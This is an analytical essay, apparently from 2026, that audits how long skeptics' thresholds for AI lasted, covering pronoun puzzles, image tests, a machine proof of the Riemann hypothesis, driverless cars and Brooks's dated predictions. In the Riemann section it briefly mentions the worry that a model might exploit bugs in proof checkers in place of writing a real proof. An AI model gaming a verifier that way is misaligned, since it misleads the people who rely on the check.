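A 2016 contest offered $25,000 for a score of 90%, but no entrant got past the first round, which used simpler pronoun problems. The later scores below are for a standard set of 273 schema questions, on which guessing gives 50% and people score somewhat above 90%.

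| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry (first-round problems) | 58% |
| 2018 | Google language models | 64% |
| Early 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 71% |
| Mid-2019 | Google's BERT, after practice on similar problems | 72% |
| Late 2019 | Facebook's RoBERTa, after practice on WinoGrande | 90% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, without such practice | 88% |

Machines crossed Levesque's threshold in 2019, eight years after he set it. They did so by training on large bodies of text, which he had thought might not help much.

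WinoGrande, the practice material in the table, is also a harder test than the original Winograd schemas. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released it in 2019 after paying people to write about 44,000 problems and filtering out those that a program could answer from word associations. People scored 94% on it, while the best model scored 79%, well below the 90% it reached on the original schemas. The researchers took the gap as a warning that the original scores might overstate machines' common sense. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5%. Because WinoGrande is a new test, its results don't undo the 2019 crossing on the original schemas.

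In 2022 Davis and Morgenstern wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They accepted that language models had beaten the challenge but denied that the models had acquired common sense. They thought the schemas had proved a weaker test of common sense than expected.

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" may be right about the schemas, and it deserves credit for stating plainly in its title that the challenge had been beaten. But, as with chess, the experts had misjudged how well a machine could do without the ability the test was meant to measure, and they should now be less confident about the next test that seems to require common sense.

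### Cats, dogs and a bathroom scale

Some engineers relied on machines' poor image recognition to keep websites secure. In 2007 Jeremy Elson and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Asirra, which showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs from an animal adoption site and asked them to pick out the cats. People got all twelve right 99.6% of the time. Elson and colleagues expected the test to keep programs out "barring a major advance in machine vision". The auditor should include this claim, but only as a claim that success would mean a major advance in vision, because they did not make passing the test a requirement for real AI.

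They estimated that a vision program would label about 60% of single photographs correctly. It would then solve a set of twelve with probability

0.6¹² ≈ 0.2%.

Within a year Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, had a program that classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly, which gave it about a 10% chance of solving a full set of 12 (0.827¹²). That made Asirra unsafe, because an attacker can keep trying. In early 2014 Pierre Sermanet won a public contest on the same kind of photographs with a neural network that was 98.9% accurate, enough to solve about 88% of sets. Machines crossed the lenient threshold in one year and a stricter one, solving most sets, in seven. Golle's program used existing techniques and was hardly a major advance, so the prediction that one would follow failed in 2008, though the neural networks of 2014 fit it much better.

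Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, chose a far harder picture for his 2012 essay, *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. The photograph shows a man weighing himself while President Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and colleagues look on, laughing. To get the joke, Karpathy wrote, a viewer has to recognize the scale, know that pressing on it raises the reading, realize that the man can't see Obama's foot, and understand why the onlookers are amused. It also helps to know that presidents don't usually do this. Karpathy doubted that computers could learn all this without something like human experience of the world.

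In March 2023 OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining why a photograph of a phone with a huge, outdated monitor plug in its charging port was funny. Under a lenient reading of Karpathy's threshold, this is the best date for its crossing, about ten and a half years after his essay. Karpathy's own picture is now a poor test because his essay explains the joke. A stricter coder could use unpublished photographs and ask follow-up questions, such as what number the man would see if Obama lifted his foot. Karpathy also wrote of understanding the picture as people do, and someone who takes that phrase literally will not accept any list of correct answers as sufficient.

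### How long the thresholds lasted

| Threshold | Set in | Crossed in | Years | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right "pen" in new sentences | 1960 | 2019 | 59 | The evidence comes from pronoun puzzles |
| Approaching professional translation | 1962 | 2018 | 56 | One language pair, news only |
| Matching professionals on whole documents | 1960 | 2025, for some languages | 65 | The scores may miss inconsistency |
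| Asirra, some sets | 2007 | 2008 | 1 | None about the score |
| Asirra, most sets | 2007 | 2014 | 7 | None about the score |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 | Whether they test common sense |
| Explaining a funny photograph | 2012 | 2023 | 10 | Whether explaining is understanding |
| Hofstadter's easy examples | 2018 | By 2023 | 5 | Whether they say anything about literature |

The thresholds from the 1960s lasted more than half a century, and those set since 2007 lasted about a decade at most. Thresholds may now be crossed sooner, but the table can't establish this, because any recent threshold that has already been crossed must have been crossed quickly. The rows also aren't independent, because almost every crossing from 2014 onward came from neural networks that learned from very large collections of examples. A skeptic who misjudged that one method could therefore be wrong about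 "pen", pronouns and photographs together.

Disputes were mildest where the task had an answer key. Nobody disputed the number of cats Sermanet's network had identified, and critics of the Winograd results accepted the scores and questioned only what they meant. With translation, people still disagree about the score itself, because it depends on who judges, how good the human translator was and whether the judges read the whole document.

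## Mathematics and original work

Mathematics ought to be easier to audit than translation, because nobody has to score a proof out of 100. Even so, one of its earliest threshold claims is hard to settle. Paul Armer's 1960 paper reports the demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem before anyone could say that it thinks. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

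aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that he had a proof, and mathematicians had been looking for one ever since. Armer replied that by this standard no human had yet thought.

His reply rules out the demand as a necessary condition for thinking, since the people who made it would also have failed it. It makes more sense as a sufficient condition, because a machine that did what mathematicians had failed to do for three centuries would have shown something remarkable, whatever one called it.

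### Void, or worth a substitute?

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor in 1994, and published it in 1995, before any machine had proved the theorem. A machine could still produce a proof today, but it could learn from Wiles's. If the threshold was to prove the theorem first, no machine can ever meet it, and the claim is void.

Before replacing a problem that people have since solved, the auditor should ask why the skeptic chose it. Someone who bet that a machine would prove Fermat's last theorem before people did was betting on that theorem, and the bet ended in 1995. Armer's critics presumably chose the theorem because it was famous and nobody could prove it. A later skeptic, in Plus Magazine's *Will machine learning replace mathematicians*, doubted that computers could find and prove "results such as Fermat's last theorem",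 which covers a whole class of problems. For claims like these, it is fairer to substitute an equally hard open problem. The auditor should still publish the totals with and without the substitute, because the skeptic never agreed to it.

An auditor choosing problems in December 2026 risks picking one because a machine has just solved it, so a list that someone else drew up earlier is safer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and before 2026 people had solved only one. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, which was already a century old when Armer wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), calls it the problem that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters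 still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky is recalling three decades of conversation rather than reporting a count, but his account reduces the worry that the problem was chosen in hindsight.

The choice of problem matters little here, because either way the date falls 66 years after Armer's paper. If the rule accepts any Millennium problem, the date is 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The date moves to 20 November if the rule requires the Riemann hypothesis.

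### What the models did and what people did

Contest results don't meet the demand for original work that replaced the earlier threshold. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and former medalists marked OpenAI's. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the solutions and expected a gifted teenager to find them in a few hours.

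The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were about research problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 papers in 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. People chose the problems and, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), mostly gave the model a single prompt. If each family answers one problem, the model got somewhere with about 9% of those it tried:

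372 / 4,000 = 0.093.

An auditor who drew a substitute at random from the 4,000 would therefore probably have drawn one that the model failed to solve.

The checking was uneven. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Retraction Watch attributed the withdrawal of three preprints to a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

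The Riemann hypothesis is a much closer match for Fermat's last theorem. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any large number stays about as close as it could to a known formula. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English.

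Alpöge says he set the direction by trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and steering the search toward another where they might. Claude then did much of the technical work and outpaced him near the end, partly in a branch of number theory that he says he has not mastered. Armer's critics did not require the machine to work alone, and Wiles had help too. It seems reasonable to count the threshold as crossed, with a note about the human partner. A coder who requires the machine to work alone would have to rely on the October manuscripts, whose assorted problems are harder to compare with Fermat's Last Theorem.

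The proof was 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading. Volunteers certified it the day after its release, as described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. Rubinstein ran his own check and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

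Several programs checked the Riemann proof because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He had recently written one of the checkers, and it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

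### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, thought machines would never match what mathematicians do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he developed J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. For any formal system F covered by the theorem, Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

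Penrose then supposed that F contains every method mathematicians use to convince themselves beyond doubt. They would trust F, since it consists of their own methods, so they could see that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so F does not contain all their methods, which contradicts the assumption. Because every computer program can be matched by a formal system, Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not running a program.

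The usual objection is about trust. F can itself prove the statement

if F is consistent, then G,

so the only thing a person adds is the belief that F is consistent. That is easy for a short list of axioms. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in a 1994 review that a program matching human mathematicians might be far too long and complicated for anyone to know that it was sound. Penrose had considered such unknowable programs and found them implausible, partly because natural selection had no reason to equip our ancestors for advanced mathematics. The argument also needs mathematicians to be consistent, at least once they have corrected their mistakes.

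The testable part of Penrose's view is that people can establish some mathematics that computers cannot. Machines' successes can't fully refute this, just as Deep Blue's victory did not refute Dreyfus's sentence about games, because there might always be one more theorem. A theorem that people had proved, but that machines kept failing to prove without seeing the human proof, would be evidence for Penrose. Gödel sentences don't provide such a theorem, because nobody has written down the system that is supposed to contain all of a mathematician's methods, so nobody can identify that system's Gödel sentence. If Penrose's argument implied that computers would lag behind people at hard research problems, the results of 2026 count heavily against it. Those results don't refute the strictly logical claim, but that claim is of little use for forecasting.

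Penrose's other claim is that mathematicians see such truths by understanding them, and that computation cannot produce understanding. He illustrated this in the 1994 book with a chess position in which a wall of pawns protects White. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, captured a rook with one of the pawns and opened the wall, which a person who understood the position would not have done.

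If a machine plays the right move or proves the Riemann hypothesis, we still don't know whether it understands anything. But such successes make proving theorems weaker evidence of human-style understanding. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he concedes that language models can now clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights. Penrose could accept that and still deny that the models understand, but he could no longer give their inability to prove hard theorems as his reason.

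### Originality

A much older objection is that machines only do what people tell them. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned to play better than he did, made the same point in *Science* in 1960, writing that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This is true in the sense that the consequences of any set of axioms are already in the axioms, but that applies equally to the consequences people derive. Lovelace's wording is testable, and the Riemann proof refutes it for modern computers, because nobody knew the proof and so nobody knew how to order a machine to carry it out.

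In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into the Lovelace test. A program passes if it produces something, such as a story, and its designer cannot explain how. The output must come from a process the program can repeat, not from a hardware fault. The designer may study the program at length, and someone with the same knowledge and resources may take the designer's place.

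The result of the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The designer of a neural network can say that it learned from certain texts, and can in principle trace every multiplication behind a given sentence. If that is enough, no ordinary program can ever pass. If the designer has to say, in terms a person can follow, why the network wrote this sentence and not another, then today's chatbots pass with almost everything they write, including their mistakes. Neither reading picks out original work. A program that passed could also fail later, when researchers found better ways to examine it, even though the story it had written would be just as original as before. An auditor should therefore record the test as unresolved because it lacks a usable rule, and not as void, since no event has made it impossible to settle.

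A rule for music is easier to apply, since listeners can judge a piece without knowing who wrote it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that there was "no way a program will write anything beautiful" until programs had emotions as complex as ours. This claim about music has the same form as his claims about chess and translation.

The composer David Cope wrote a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, that split a composer's works into fragments and recombined them according to patterns it found in the works. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a pianist play one piece by Bach, one by Cope's program in Bach's style, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners voted that the program's piece was by Bach and that Larson's was by the computer.

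On a lenient reading, the music only has to pass for a great composer's, and a machine crossed the threshold after 18 years. But one vote on three pieces is weak evidence, and Cope chose which of the program's works to present. Hofstadter had also allowed in 1979 that programs might produce "forgeries", shallow imitations of earlier music. He made that exception before the concert, so it should count. A strict test would use new music in no existing composer's style, and someone would still have to decide what counts as beautiful.

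### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar distinction about proofs in a joint statement published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that companies racing to produce answers will leave that work undone.

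The statement is not a threshold claim, because its signatories set no condition for AI to count as real. But it gives less weight to a test that a machine had just passed, so its date matters. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett places it three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement. The Riemann proof came ten weeks after the statement.

The underlying view is much older. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding. He noted that people had been uneasy about a computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, on coloring maps, because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had described human understanding as the goal of mathematical research by June 2026, in comments that Leiden University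 (2026) published about the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. Even those comments came after at least one AI success. Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026) dates the declaration to two weeks after OpenAI publicized a model's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, though its drafters had by then been at work for eight months.

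Before machines crossed these thresholds, mathematicians had already said that understanding was the goal. The September statement adds that solving a famous problem no longer guarantees new understanding. That lesson, like the earlier one from chess, comes from machines' successes, and it may well be correct. The signatories' own records would show which of them had made the same point earlier.

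Mathematicians also differ on whether understanding is mainly a means of solving problems or the reason for solving them. Gowers, also a Fields medalist, declined to sign partly because of this difference, which he had described as a spectrum in an essay 25 years earlier. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), replied that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

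The Riemann proof soon became a good example of what worried the signatories. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three companies' AI models, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The signatories had assigned mathematicians the task of simplifying proofs, among other jobs, although a shorter proof is not necessarily one that people understand.

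## Driving, medicine, housework, employment and economic growth

A few months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home. Children of three or four do this easily. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

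Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had up to a billion years to improve perception and movement, but abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills work so well that people hardly notice them, which makes them look simple. If he was right, machines should cross thresholds for physical work later than those for thought and language.

### Driving

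In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. Their book, *The New Division of Labor*, placed tasks on a scale from those with clear rules, such as arithmetic, to those whose rules nobody could work out. They put a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic at the second end, because the driver has to make sense of a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. They drew a consequence for jobs, and MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* presented the book as an account of a labor market with a widening gap between high-skill and low-skill work. An auditor can include the claim together with that consequence, as with Bar-Hillel's claim.

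A later book reported that Levy and Murnane considered driving in traffic "not automatable". This paraphrase does not specify what counts as automating driving. It could mean that a car can make a turn in traffic, make it as safely as a person, or drive anywhere a person can. Cars would meet these three standards at very different dates.

By 2023 General Motors' Cruise and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, were carrying the public around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts Waymo at 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. Taxis that make that many trips through a city have to cope with oncoming traffic, so machines crossed the lenient threshold after 19 years at most. Levy and Murnane could still be right that nobody can write out the rules, since driverless cars rely heavily on networks trained on examples. Dreyfus's admirers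 defend him in the same way.

Cruise also shows why safety should be assessed separately. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Waymo's record is much better. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, Waymo reported 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. This was a 95% reduction, so human drivers would have had about 55 / 0.95 = 58 such crashes.

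| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any injury | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The gap between 58 and 3 is far too large to be luck. The figure most relevant to the left turn comes from an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which eWeek summarizes. In that study, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers.

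The comparison has limits. According to an older version of Waymo's safety page, the human figures cover surface streets but not freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and that the rarity of catastrophic crashes also limits the data. Over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths, an equally dangerous fleet would cause none about 5% of the time (e⁻³), so a record without deaths would be weaker evidence than the injury record. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a strict coder could ask for a comparison with sober professionals. Still, "as safe as people" most naturally means people as they actually drive, and machines crossed that threshold on city streets by 2025.

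### The people behind driverless cars

Brooks objects that these cars are not really driverless. Waymo has staff whom passengers can call, and when a car has trouble, other staff can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Waymo also pays gig workers to do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dead traffic signals that the staff fell behind and stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

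How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that people believed it to be every few miles. Data that Waymo has since filed with California's regulator, which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed, give a much lower rate. In the third quarter of 2026 the cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles:

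33,300,000 / 161,824 ≈ 206 miles per stop,

or about four stops for every hundred rides. The count may miss requests that staff answered while a car kept moving, so the two figures might not measure quite the same thing. Even so, a taxi driver who phoned the office once every 200 miles would still be driving the taxi. An auditor who thinks otherwise can add a version of the rule that forbids remote help, and that version is open.

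Waymo's robotaxis cannot yet go "anywhere a person can drive". They were serving 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for the twelve largest services add up to at least 3,855 square kilometers, or about 1,500 square miles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The latest expansion, in October, added nearly 250 square miles (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Together, these areas make up about 0.05% of the land in the United States. That fraction understates the service's reach, because people do much of their driving in cities, but anyone with a license may also drive on a farm track in Montana in January. As of January 2026, Waymo had made no promises about cities that get a lot of snow. It also took its cars off freeways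 in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to put them back at the end of July.

| Reading of "a computer can drive" | Crossed | Years since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the public through city traffic with nobody at the wheel | By 2023 | At most 19 |
| Does so at least as safely as the average person | By 2025, on city streets | At most 21 |
| Drives anywhere a person can | Open | More than 22 |

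### Medicine and care

A claim about AI doctors also needs to be split into separate tasks, because doctors do several kinds of work. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni listed AI doctors, along with driverless cars, as warning signs of much more powerful AI. Reading a scan is one of these tasks and has a fairly clear standard. An auditor could collect scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data, wait until biopsies or later illness revealed the right answers, and compare the machine's readings with those of radiologists who had read the same scans.

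A machine could read scans better than any radiologist and still leave much of the job to people. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have cancer. The machine finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, about 50. Someone then has to decide which of the 59 should have a biopsy, perform it, explain the result and discuss treatment with a frightened patient who also has a heart condition.

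A consultation comes closer to a doctor's whole job because the doctor has to decide what to ask. The fairest test would assign patients at random to an AI or a doctor and follow their health afterwards. Having doctors rate the transcripts would be quicker, but they could be swayed by a machine that sounds thorough. Trials with actors who play patients have a related weakness, since actors know which symptoms matter and sick people often don't. The auditor should record a separate date for each of these results and count the whole job as done only when a machine can also examine and treat people.

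The economist William Nordhaus imagined a future in which computers would diagnose patients and prescribe treatment, while people attached the monitors and plugged in the equipment. Moravec's paradox would also lead one to expect machines to take over diagnosis and prescribing before the physical work.

In January 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help an old person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He reported that by mid-2026 nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these reliably. The work requires holding up a person who may slip or grab at the robot without warning, and Brooks thinks no current robot senses and controls force well enough to do it safely. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they are too weak to support anyone.

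### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The best-known household threshold is from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted that nobody would ever make a robot able to "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee". *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the prediction to a July 2007 interview in *PC World*. MIRI takes the quoted words from a 2011 article by other researchers, so an auditor should check the interview before scoring them. Those researchers turned the prediction into a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. Wozniak's entry should not include the link to AGI, because the researchers added it.

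One success would refute "never", but the rule has to define success. The robot must not have seen the house before. It has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and use whatever kind of coffee maker the owner has, without a remote operator. According to Brooks, companies show videos of humanoid robots handling objects on their own, but at live demonstrations a person controls them remotely.

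A strict coder would also want the robot to be reliable. Suppose the test uses 20 kitchens and the robot has to succeed in at least 18. A robot with a 70% chance in each kitchen would almost certainly make coffee in at least one, and so refute Wozniak, but it would pass the strict test less than 4% of the time.

Brooks's evidence suggests leaving the strict version open. He complains that the "homes" in robot demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He has a stake in the argument because he sells robots and dislikes the current fashion for humanoid ones. He also has unusual experience, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. His point is less decisive for the lenient version, because a robot that cannot manage stairs might still make coffee in a ground-floor apartment.

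### Brooks's dated predictions

Most skeptics in this audit didn't date their thresholds. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dozens of dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He didn't present them as tests of whether AI is real, so they belong in a separate list of skeptical forecasts.

The count can leave out his predictions about space travel, electric cars, flying cars and the opinions of journalists and investors. Two predictions dated 2023, about package-delivery vehicles and self-parking garages, are hard to score because he didn't comment on how they turned out in his 2026 scorecard. That leaves seven predictions whose dates have arrived and one that events overtook before its date.

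| What would not happen before the date | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Held |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Held, on Brooks's scoring |
| A laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term memory and no repetitive habits | 2023 | Held |
| A driverless lane with faster, closely spaced cars | 2024 | Held |
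| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Held |
| A laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | Held |
| A laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home | 2026 | Held |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Missed by 2024 on a lenient reading |

Brooks has seven successes and one miss, which is a good record for a skeptic, and many readers in 2018 thought him far too pessimistic. His two predictions about lanes deserve little credit as forecasts of AI because they depended on someone deciding to build the lanes. Without them, he has five successes and one miss.

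A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right, because it still counts as correct if the thing happens fifty years later or never. Anyone can build a perfect record by choosing dates close to the present. Brooks mostly didn't do this, and he says he was slightly too optimistic overall. But a count made today is biased against him, because it includes the early failures among his later dates and none of the eventual successes. His taxi prediction, for example, could fail in 2024 but could not succeed until 2032.

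His one miss concerns a service with arbitrary stops, which he described in 2018 as what Uber and ordinary taxis already offered. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted, but added that there were humans in the loop. His original wording supports a better objection. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so the stops are not quite arbitrary. An auditor should record a miss on the lenient reading and an open claim on the strict one.

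In mid-2026, Brooks declared the outcome of several more predictions before their deadlines, including his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He relaxed the criterion to allow remote operators and still expected to be right. Waymo planned to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and he did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027. It had reached 14 by September 2026, so it would now have to grow by a factor of about 3.6 to reach 50 by the end of 2027. He will probably be right, but the auditor can wait until then to score the prediction.

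### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an employment test. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. He wanted to measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do. His lecture slides list a sample of jobs, including convention planner, receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

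The sample spans the divide that Moravec described, so it is a much harder test than any exam. A machine that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't carry shingles up a ladder. The test is also better defined than most, because employers already have ways of deciding whether someone can do a job. Nilsson said machines should be able to do the work, which doesn't require anyone to hire them. Unions, licensing laws and customers who prefer a human receptionist could keep people employed long after machines had passed.

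The fraction depends heavily on whether one counts jobs or tasks. If a machine can do nine of the ten tasks in each of ten jobs, it can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. If it then learns the missing task in five of those jobs, the share of tasks it can do rises only to 95%, but the share of jobs rises from zero to 50%. A slow rise in one measure can therefore accompany a sudden rise in the other, and a skeptic and an enthusiast can each pick the measure that suits them. Nilsson wrote about jobs. The strict threshold, all ordinary jobs, is still open after 21 years because it includes household and care work that robots cannot yet do.

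### Did physical thresholds take longer?

Skeptics set most of the tests of thought in the 1960s, when computers were far less powerful, so comparing waiting times directly would mislead. Chess took 31 years and driving at most 19, but that is little evidence that driving was easier. Comparing thresholds set at about the same time is fairer. Of those set between 2002 and 2012, machines passed the cat and dog photographs in 7 years on the stricter reading, the Winograd schemas in 8, the funny photograph in about 10 and a short Turing test in 23. Driving took up to 19 years on its most lenient reading. The strict coffee test remains unpassed after 19 years and the employment test after 21.

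The physical thresholds do seem to have lasted longer, though seven cases picked for their fame cannot establish this firmly. The evolutionary explanation for this pattern is less convincing than the pattern itself. Recognizing faces and animals is an ancient skill, and machines were doing it well by the mid-2010s, a decade before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If older skills were harder for machines, the order should have been reversed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which ones will be hard.

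A lack of data may explain more. The internet supplied huge amounts of text and labeled photographs, but nobody had recorded what it feels like to steady a falling person or loosen a jar lid. Brooks similarly thinks the makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world. A chess program can lose a million practice games without hurting anyone, but a car that handles only 99% of left turns correctly is dangerous. If this is right, machines should meet the physical thresholds quickly once they have a cheap and safe way to practice, whereas Moravec's account gives no reason to expect that.

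### Solow's remark about productivity

Economic thresholds involve a further delay, because companies have to buy a technology and reorganize around it before it affects economic statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fortune's *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026) reports that growth in productivity, or output per hour worked, had fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, despite transistors, microchips and microprocessors.

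Like Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, Solow's was in the present tense, so nothing that happened later could make it false. People have since used it as a threshold, holding that computers, and now AI, don't matter economically until they raise productivity. Solow didn't say how large the rise must be or how long it must last. A reasonable strict rule would require several years of productivity growth at the old rate of 2.9%, and a lenient one would accept any lasting increase that economists can trace to AI.

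Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the increase has begun. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He said the economy was moving from an investment phase to a harvest phase, but that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend. The official figure for 2025 was lower, at 2.1%, according to the government text reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

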